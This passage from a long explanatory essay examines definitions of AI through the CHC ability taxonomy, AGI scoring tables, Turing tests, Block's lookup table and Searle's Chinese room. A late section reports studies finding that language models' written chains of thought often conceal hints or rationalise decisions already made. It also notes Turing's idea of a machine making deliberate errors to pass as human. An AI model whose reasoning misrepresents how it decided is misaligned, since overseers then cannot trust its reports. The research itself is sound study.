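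Because the definition uses the phrase "we associate", what counts as AI depends on people's opinions. The function doesn't have to be unique to humans. Dogs also perceive and learn, but people still associate these functions with human minds. The definition also doesn't specify who "we" are. Managers who read a consultant's guide may not make the same associations as psychologists or programmers, just as city employees in Seattle and AI researchers disagreed about licence plate readers.

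### The case for the definition

People can apply the definition without learning any theory. They know roughly what it is to recognise a face, translate a sentence or plan a route, so they can see why programs that do these things count as AI. They also don't have to decide what a program's objective is, which is sometimes unclear. For example, a program that turns speech into text plainly does something people do with their minds, but it is less obvious that it pursues a goal.

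The definition also divides the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent into smaller ones that researchers can test. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence in general without first settling what intelligence is. Testing whether a machine can transcribe a recording is much easier, and the test stays useful whichever theory of intelligence turns out to be right.

Defining AI by human cognitive functions may be most useful in the study of work. Rai and colleagues used this definition to study digital labour platforms, websites through which customers buy services such as transcription or IT consulting. They analysed the work task by task because economists had found that this shows in detail how people and machines depend on one another. A machine may replace a person in a task, as when software writes a report of a sports match. It may also complement the person, as when an engineer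 enters design goals and cost limits and a program generates designs to choose from. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which mental tasks the machine can do and which still need a person, and a general measure of how well the machine pursues its goals would reveal little about that.

Michael Chui, one of the guide's three authors, defended the word "cognitive" on similar grounds in the CXOTalk interview *AI Research*. When the interviewer objected that matching patterns is not really thinking, Chui answered that, in economic terms, there is "work that we think of as involving intelligence", and that recognising patterns is part of what makes salespeople and managers effective. This is a good answer for an economist, who wants to know what a machine can do for an employer, but it does not settle whether pattern matching is thinking, and Chui did not try to do so.

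### How psychologists sort cognitive functions

Psychology offers more systematic lists of cognitive functions than "perceiving, reasoning, learning." Psychologists have built these lists mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at continuing number series might also tend to be good at puzzles with abstract shapes, even if their vocabularies are ordinary. A psychologist would then infer that the two tests draw on a common ability, which vocabulary tests draw on less.

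The best-known scheme of this kind is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, or CHC, which takes its name from the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and report that almost all the major tests that clinicians give to individuals have come to follow it, openly or not. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version by Kevin McGrew that has three levels. At the top is a single general factor, which psychologists call *g* and which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities. In between are 16 broad ones:

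- **Reasoning and knowledge:** fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension and general knowledge, specialist knowledge, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing
- **Memory:** short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval
- **Senses:** vision, hearing, smell, touch, the sense of movement
- **Speed and movement:** speed of thought, reaction time, speed of movement, control of movement

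Rai and colleagues' list does not match McGrew's scheme well. They list perceiving as a single item, but McGrew divides it into several broad abilities. Reasoning and problem solving, which they list separately, both fall largely under fluid reasoning in McGrew's scheme. McGrew includes a broad ability for making decisions quickly, but none for making good decisions or for creativity.

CHC is limited as a list of what minds do because factor analysis depends on differences between people. If everyone could do something equally well, their scores would not vary and factor analysis would not identify it as an ability. The groupings also hold only for the population that took the tests. People with large vocabularies usually have at least adequate memory for yesterday's events, but a machine that learned its vocabulary in a different way may not. CHC can therefore supply a careful list of functions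 to test, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine that passes one test will pass a related one.

### One function, all of them, and the pocket calculator

Rai and colleagues must think that a machine can qualify as AI without performing every function on their list, since their examples include Google's translation service and the software that detects copycat apps in its app store. Requiring every function would instead define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which McKinsey's explainer describes as AI with capabilities comparable to a person's. Everything short of that falls under narrow AI, which the explainer describes as AI for a specific and well-defined problem. It gives ChatGPT as an example, although ChatGPT can discuss tax law and write poems, which are very different problems. Neither label describes the wide range between performing one function and performing all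 of them.

If performing one human cognitive function is enough to count as AI, a pocket calculator seems to qualify, though hardly anyone calls it AI. Psychologists include arithmetic in their test batteries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) asked people to solve simple puzzles as a comparison for language models, and banned them from using calculators. The ban would have been pointless if a calculator did none of the mental work.

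People call a program that recognises faces AI, even though it does only one step of a larger job, such as deciding whom to let into a building. A calculator also does only one step. A shopper who wants to know which packet of rice is cheaper has to work out that the price should be divided by the weight, and the calculator does the division. So even if the relevant function is solving problems, doing only the last step doesn't explain why a calculator isn't called AI.

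Wm Leler, a programmer, gave a better reply in a 1985 message to an online discussion group, which Rapaport reproduces. Leler suggested that AI deals with problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, but which must have one because some intelligent being solves them. His example was recognising an animal's face in a picture, which infants can do but programmers at the time could not explain. Long division does not qualify because its method has been in schoolbooks for centuries, which explains why the calculator never seemed like AI to people who grew up with it. A serious drawback is that problems would drop out of AI once they were solved, as they do under the 1971 suggestion that Rapaport quotes.

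One could also accept that a calculator is AI to a very small degree, but a legislator would still need a threshold to exclude calculators from a rule for AI systems.

### When associations change

McKinsey's explainer treats calculation as something that machines "have long been faster at" than people, and applies the term AI to newer skills. This suggests another way to exclude the calculator, since people may have stopped associating arithmetic with human minds once machines took it over. Wikipedia's editors call this general pattern the AI effect, in which people stop treating tasks as signs of intelligence once machines can do them. The standard example is optical character recognition, the conversion of pictures of text into editable text, which stopped being considered AI when it became routine. A programmer whom Rapaport quotes recalled in 1994 that menus and the mouse had once been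 considered an AI technique, because a menu is a list of words that the computer understands.

The effect is a problem for the cognitive-function definition if "associate" refers to what people currently associate with human minds. A program that reads text could then stop being AI without any change to its code, because people elsewhere no longer associated reading with human minds. Much of what the early AI laboratories built would also no longer be AI, which would make the field's history harder to write.

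However, the definition permits this shift without requiring it. The AI effect is a real tendency, but it is weaker and less regular than the jokes about it suggest. People have often gone on associating a task with human minds after machines learned to do it. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Wikipedia's 2016 article still listed advanced chess programs as AI. A licence plate reader performs character recognition, yet most of the researchers whom Krafft and colleagues surveyed called it AI.

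People can reasonably stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Someone might have expected that only a machine with wide-ranging intelligence could beat a chess champion, and then learned that a machine could do it while being useless at everything else. That person has learned something about chess, so changing their mind about what chess shows is sensible and shouldn't be described as moving the goalposts.

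Fixing the list of functions at a particular date would stop what counts as AI from changing over time, but someone would have to choose the date. A list from the 1940s, when companies and governments still employed people to do calculations by hand, would include arithmetic, so calculators would count as AI. A list from today might leave out some of what the field was founded to achieve.

The definition has the opposite difficulty with abilities that people lack. Greater speed alone is not a problem, because a fast computer is still calculating, even if it does as many calculations in a second as a person could do in more than 31 billion years, as McKinsey's explainer says the fastest ones do. New kinds of ability are harder to classify. Wikipedia's 2022 article lists wireless signals, sonar and radar among the inputs that machines can use to perceive the world. A machine that uses radio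 waves to locate people behind a wall performs a human-associated function if one calls this "perceiving", but not if one calls it "sensing radio waves".

Whether a machine counts as AI under this definition depends on how broadly one describes the function. Broad descriptions include abilities that no person has, but they also include thermostats, which perceive the temperature. Narrow descriptions exclude thermostats, along with much of what makes some machines interesting. A machine whose abilities had no human counterpart under any natural description would not be AI, however well it solved problems that mattered to it or to its makers. This is a milder form of Wang's worry that some definitions make non-human intelligence impossible.

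### Attempts to make the list exact

Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, tried to remove some of this vagueness, though for AGI rather than for AI in general. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and they use CHC to specify what this means. Ten domains count for 10% each, and each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. The paper describes tasks and gives examples rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, partly because companies can train their models on a fixed set. A person grades the system, so two graders may give somewhat different scores.

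They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are now most useful as an example of how the method works.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
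| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, finding a rule, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | changing and reversing a short list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | recognising objects, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
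| Speed | reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They also argue that developers hide the gaps by using a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier work every time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. They do not give credit for this, because rereading takes more and more computation and breaks down over weeks of work. Someone who cared only about getting the task done might give credit for as long as the method worked.

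Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, a calculator could earn at most 3%, with 2% for arithmetic and 1% for quick calculation. It would probably earn less, because the arithmetic tasks include word problems. They set no minimum score for counting as AI, so this score does not determine whether a calculator is AI.

Two replies from the same month criticise how the points are added up. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information can count as generally intelligent, however many points it collects elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Under a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero overall because each scored zero in a memory domain.

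A score of zero seems too harsh. Some people with brain injuries can form almost no new memories, yet nobody concludes that they have no intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be badly impaired, and they recommend reporting all ten scores with the total. The dispute matters less to their definition than it may appear, because they count a system as an AGI only at 100%, and full marks in every domain give 100% on any average. The weights affect only how far a system seems to be from AGI.

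A system's score for generality depends on which domains are included. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but includes sensory and motor ability, on the grounds that the body is central to human cognition. It proposes a score with five domains, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. Sensory and motor ability has half the weight, and the other four domains (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning) share the rest. A program without a body could therefore score at most 50%, even if it reasoned perfectly. A machine with full marks for sensing and moving and none for reasoning would also score 50%, which makes the score hard to accept as a measure of how many cognitive functions a system has.

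CHC gives no basis for choosing between these options. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of several definitions of AGI, distinguishes the theory from its application to AI. Psychologists developed the theory without any interest in judging machines, which is a reason to trust it, but the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them lack this independence. The audit also finds the definition unclear on whether a machine that performs only when prompted would pass. People mostly decide for themselves when to remember or plan something, and a test in which an examiner asks every question cannot show whether a machine does too.

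The human standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues only partly matches what people can do. Generating images and short videos counts for 3% of the score, but no person can produce a video of someone typing without equipment. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing. They acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in every area tested, and few people with a university degree would reach it. The score is therefore a poor guide to who has a mind or how good that mind is. However, the test's list defines the functions more clearly than the phrase "we associate" does, because the list stays the same when machines improve and anyone can look it up.

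### Uneven and unreliable abilities

A fixed list of functions still doesn't specify how often a system must succeed at them, and recent models show why this matters. Kelly and colleagues note that models that have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, still fail at tasks that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often models fail at such tasks. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

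The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and at least three of four people got it right. They then tested 18 models, taking six answers to each question, and scored them in several ways.

An example shows why the scores can differ so much. Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Its accuracy on a single try is five in six, or 83%. Picking four of the six answers at random always yields at least one right answer, so the model scores 100% if only one must be right. It scores 33% if all four must be right, because only five of the 15 possible picks leave out the wrong answer. The strictest measure is the probability that all 16 answers for a family are right, four for each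 of its four questions.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In every family they got at least one of the 16 answers right. On the strictest measure their scores averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%, and weaker models' scores fell much further.

A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did far better, so their mistakes must cluster in a minority of families, and they are close to perfect in the rest. Someone using such a model could rely on it for most simple tasks but might not know in advance which ones to check.

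The selection of questions makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. People also do less well against the models than the exam's name suggests. On the original questions, individual people working without tools were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. People also miscount mugs, and they might do so more often if they had to answer 16 such questions in a row.

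The mistakes are also unevenly distributed across the functions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, which was partly expected because 58% of the questions include an image. But giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, which suggests that the models have trouble extracting information from an image rather than reasoning about it. *HumanSightBench* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that had been checked to make sure people could solve them, and the best model reached 65.6% even with three attempts at each question.

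Reading shows how hard it is to decide whether machines can perform a cognitive function. Character recognition is the usual example of a solved problem that people no longer call AI. Yet reading text in images, including handwriting and distorted lettering, is one of the exam's 20 categories, included because current models failed such questions. Machines mastered clean printed text long ago, but whether they can "read" depends on which texts one includes and how many errors one allows.

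The same difficulty affects the study of work, where the definition is most useful. In 2019 Rai and colleagues expected AI to suit tasks that call for speed, accuracy and reliability, and people to suit those that call for creativity, empathy and judgement. A company that wants software to read thousands of photographed invoices without supervision needs to know how often the model will fail and on which invoices, not only that it can do the task. Until the company knows this, an employee may have to check the results.

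## Whether performing a cognitive function amounts to cognition

A company that uses software to read invoices can check whether the figures are right without knowing how the software works. This leaves open whether the software is really reading or only producing what a reader would produce. The cognitive-function definition does not settle the question, because "perform" can mean either. The ambiguity also makes the definition hard to place in Russell and Norvig's grid, which separates thinking from acting.

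Philosophers have argued mostly through thought experiments about whether performing a cognitive function amounts to cognition. Alan Turing, Ned Block and John Searle each imagined a machine whose answers are as good as a person's, and drew different conclusions.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to identify the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in the original game if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man also takes the woman's place, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.

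Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with this game. The game avoids a dispute about how people use the word "think" and separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, so a machine is not disadvantaged by lacking skin or a voice. The questions can cover almost any subject, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers the sum with 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later suggests that a machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

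Turing's case for his test is clearest in his reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and that people credit one another with thinking because of what they say and do. In an oral examination, a few follow-up questions show whether a student understands a subject or has learned the answers by heart. If a machine could discuss its own sonnet as well as a good student could, it would be inconsistent to accept this evidence from the student and reject it from the machine.

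The best reply is that people have evidence about one another besides conversation. They know that other people have the same kind of brain, which is a reason to expect that the same words come from the same kind of process. They have no such reason with a machine, so they have to rely more on the conversation.

Turing did not make passing his test a requirement for thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thinking that the machine would lose the imitation game. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays the game well. Failing the test would therefore not show that a machine doesn't think, though passing could be evidence that it does.

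### Machines that pass the test

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the person from the machine after five minutes. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person.

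The systems were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looks for key words and answers with stock phrases. If someone mentions their father, for example, ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind about him. Some of the models received little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the person, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

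| System | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators in both groups took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human more often than they chose the actual human. The result for LLaMa among the undergraduates is weaker. It comes from 108 games, so the true rate at which students took it for the human could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and they may have had some ability to spot it. Jones and Bergen then ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

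These models passed the usual version of the test, but it is less clear what the test measured. Turing predicted, in effect, that a machine would win 30% of the time, and ELIZA, which uses a few keyword rules, came close to that among the Prolific participants. Some interrogators picked it as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators tested a witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human.

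Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly, and the effect of the persona supports this. Undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 to be human 28% of the time without instructions on how to sound like a shy teenager and 69% of the time with them, though the instructions presumably did not make it better at reasoning. The experiment shows that ordinary people cannot pick out a suitably instructed model in a short conversation, but not whether experts could, or whether anyone could after several hours. The cognitive-function definition does not require such imitation, since a machine can perform a function without doing it as a human would.

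### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that better judges would not make the Turing test an adequate test of intelligence. He granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge. Intelligence in conversation would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. Block described a machine that has this capacity but is, in his view, no more intelligent than a toaster.

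Block starts from every conversation that people could type in an hour. Their number is finite because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A very large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores them all. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is over.

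Block argues that the machine can reply sensibly to anything but is not intelligent, since a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a machine produces its replies. He compares the machine to a man whose chess people would stop admiring once they learned that he plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

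This does not mean that a machine has to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with people and write for human journals but turn out to process information quite differently. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out only one way of producing sensible replies.

The table would be enormous even if the interrogator chose each remark from only 1,000 sentences and the programmers stored one reply for each possible course of the conversation. They would need 1,000 replies to the first remark, a million to the second and a billion to the third. By the 27th remark they would need 10⁸¹ (a 1 followed by 81 zeros), which is more than most estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block assumes, arbitrarily as he admits, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which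 makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. With 10¹⁵ possible sentences for each remark, even a typical five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's experiment, with about four remarks from the interrogator, would need 10⁶⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build such a machine by saying that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every case that someone can coherently describe. Similarly, one could refute a definition of gold as any heavy yellow metal by imagining a heavy yellow metal made of different atoms, whether or not such a metal could exist.

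This answer works well against an analysis of the concept, but it has less force against a working definition in Wang's sense, because no engineer who follows the definition will ever build the table by mistake. Block considered a defence of this kind and replied that nobody had given any reason to expect the definition to be fruitful. He also discussed Newell and Simon's idea that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. That idea could exclude the table, but Block pointed out that using it this way would concede his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

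The table's impossible size also explains why behaviour is good evidence in practice. No real machine can store a reply to everything, so if it gives good answers to questions nobody foresaw, something in it must be working them out. Stored answers are a more serious worry when the questions are fixed in advance. Jones and Bergen mention the concern that language models do well on benchmarks partly by memorising, which would make a model a small lookup table for those questions.

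A child who has memorized the multiplication tables can say that seven times eight is 56 without multiplying. The child is remembering, which is also a cognitive function. Block's machine stores and retrieves text, so it arguably performs a cognitive function too, but an observer who saw only its replies would attribute the wrong function to it.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block accepted that a machine with a better program could be intelligent. A year earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) had argued that no program is enough by itself. He rejected what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other cognitive states. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind.

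Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can tell without being told that he did not eat the hamburger, and Schank's program could draw conclusions of this kind.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, identifying the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's.

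In the room, Searle does what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so the program does not make it understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. In his view, something made of other materials could also understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and whether anything does is a question for science.

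According to the systems reply, the man is part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle added that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, a stomach would understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

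The systems reply is stronger than Searle allows. He assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing that is part of him can. But a chess program can play chess even though the operating system it runs on cannot. Searle is right that the reply does not prove that the system understands Chinese, and he complains that its supporters assume it does. However, the reply does show that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the system lacks understanding.

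Intuition is also a poor guide to what a system of this size would understand. A large language model may do a hundred billion or more arithmetic operations for every word it produces. A man doing one operation a second would need over 3,000 years for each word.

Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to real hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man more symbols. This reply again assumes that nothing in the robot can understand unless the man does.

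### Functionalism and a weaker claim

People who accept the systems reply often do so because they are functionalists. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for instance, is the state that injuries usually cause and that makes people wince, worry and want it to stop. This description does not mention nerve cells, so on this view a Martian or a computer with a state that played the same role would be in pain.

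Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which identifies mental states with dispositions to behave, because the roles it uses to define mental states also include how those states affect one another. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that his lookup table has no beliefs, since nothing in it combines with desires or changes in response to evidence. The Chinese room is a harder case, because its rules could reproduce such roles in any level of detail.

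The cognitive-function definition and functionalism use the word "function" differently. For a functionalist, a function is the role of one state within a whole mind, while in the definition it is a task, such as transcribing speech or choosing a route. The definition assumes that people can describe some mental work by what it achieves and that machines can do that work, but not that whatever does the work has a mind.

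Searle could accept the weaker claim. He did not dispute that Schank's program gave the right answers. He denied that it understood the stories, and understanding is not among the seven functions that Rai and colleagues list. He would object to saying that a machine "perceives" or "reasons" in exactly the sense that people do. In his view, a thermostat perceives changes in temperature only metaphorically.

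### How language models reach their answers

Turing, Block and Searle could decide how their imaginary machines worked, but researchers have to find out how a language model works. Many models now write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that reads like a record of reasoning, before they give an answer. If a model has recalled the answer and then written an argument for it, it has performed a different function from the one it appears to perform.

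*Lie to Me* (2026) describes several ways to test whether a model's written chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer. Researchers can plant a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it, or they can cut the chain short, add mistakes or reword it and see whether the answer changes. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Young tested 12 openly available models in 2026 and found that between 39.7% and 89.9% of the reasoning was faithful, and that a model's training mattered more than its size. These wide differences suggest that the result depends heavily on the model and the test. A model's failure to mention a hint is also weak evidence that it did not reason, since people often fail to mention things that influenced them.

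Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, obtained more direct evidence by studying two models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as they answered multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and had another language model read the chain so far and judge whether it had reached an answer.

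On questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the interruptions revealed the final answer almost from the start, well before the written reasoning did. On a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe and the reader gained accuracy averaged 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones, where zero means equal rates. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so more of its written reasoning on the hard questions may have been for show. But passages in which a model went back on a step or announced a sudden insight appeared almost only in answers where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so these passages were probably not just for show.

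One model may have to work out an answer that another recalls. When Boppana and colleagues gave the easier questions to a much smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other work, where written reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to do the task.

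Models also make some decisions before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models' decisions about whether to call an outside tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the internal activity that encoded the decision, the model changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain of thought then often contained reasons for the new decision rather than against it. In those cases the written reasons cannot have produced the decision, because the researchers had changed it themselves.

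Even when a model does work out an answer, it may use a method that no person would. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, a curve that circles as it rises. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving seven places from 0 and then five more ends at 2, the last digit of 12. The researchers checked this explanation by altering the models' internal workings. The method is a way of adding, though it differs from both looking up stored sums and the column addition that schools teach.

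### Which readings of "perform" survive

If performing a function required conscious understanding, nobody could use the definition to classify machines. Searle and his critics agree on everything the man in the Chinese room does but disagree about whether anything there understands Chinese, so observing a machine more closely would not settle whether it was AI. "Perform" also cannot mean doing the work as a person does it, because that would exclude Block's hypothetical Martians, who are intelligent but process information differently from people, and language models that add by representing numbers on a helix.

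People define some cognitive functions by their results, and a machine performs these if it gets the right result by any method. Transcription is one example, since someone who needs an accurate transcript can ignore how the software works. But reasoning is a way of reaching a result. It means working out a conclusion from premises, so a machine that retrieves a conclusion someone else has drawn has not reasoned, even if it prints the same words. Similarly, a machine that was built with a skill has not learned it.

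A machine performs functions like these only if it works out the answer itself, by whatever method. Researchers can check this by looking inside the machine or by giving it problems whose answers nobody could have stored. Performing a function in this sense amounts to cognition if cognition means processing information in the relevant way, but not if it also requires awareness of doing so. A machine may perform the function on some questions and not on others. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have reasoned through many of the difficult science questions and remembered the answers to many of the easier ones, although it wrote out steps for both.

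## Intelligence as rational action

Under the rational-action definition, how intelligent a machine is depends on how far one can expect it to achieve its objectives by what it does. Someone using this definition does not need to know whether DeepSeek-R1 worked out an answer or remembered it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes reasoning, planning and learning as "in the service of acting". He had explained in an earlier talk, *Defining Intelligence* (2017), that the purpose of thinking correctly and learning quickly is to help one choose actions that are likely to succeed.

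Rai and colleagues give an open-ended list of cognitive functions but no rule for deciding what belongs on it. Defining intelligence as rational action supplies one. If cognitive functions serve action, a function belongs on the list if it helps an agent act well, and the more it helps, the more important it is. Memory, for example, is important to a taxi driver but nearly useless to a machine that sorts eggs by size.

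People also value thought that leads to no action, such as a prisoner composing poems that nobody will ever hear. The definition can largely accommodate such thought because it concerns the actions one can expect of an agent, and the prisoner could recite the poems if asked. A harder case is someone who understands a subject thoroughly but is too timid to use the knowledge, whom most people would call intelligent but ineffective. The definition does not separate intelligence from effectiveness, which counts against it on Carnap's requirement of similarity to ordinary usage.

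David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in their textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, define AI as the field that studies "the synthesis and analysis of computational agents that act intelligently". They too judge an agent only by how it acts, and they conclude that nobody can fake intelligence, since acting intelligently is being intelligent. But where Russell has a single criterion, they have four. An agent acts intelligently to the extent that:

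- its actions suit its circumstances, its goals, and the limits of its perception and computing power
- it considers short-term and long-term consequences, including effects on society and the environment
- it learns from experience
- it adapts when its environment or its goals change

Some of these follow from Russell's criterion, since an agent that learns will usually achieve more of its objectives than one that does not. But Russell's criterion does not require concern for society. A burglar who plans well and never gets caught achieves his objectives, so he is intelligent by that criterion, but he does badly on part of Poole and Mackworth's second criterion.

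### From Aristotle to the axioms

The idea behind the burglar's case goes back to Aristotle, with whom Russell begins his history of it. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for instance, deliberates about how to heal a patient, not about whether to. On this account, an action is rational if it can be expected to achieve the person's end, whether or not that end is good.

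Aristotle's account works best when one knows the outcome of each action. In 1662 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld extended it to uncertain cases by proposing that people average the values of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. Pierre Rémond de Montmort noted in 1713 that a rational player may have to act at random in some games. For example, anyone who always plays "rock" in rock, paper, scissors will soon lose to an attentive opponent. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli distinguished the value of money from its amount. A thousand coins matter more to a beggar than to a banker, so people should average utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person choosing.

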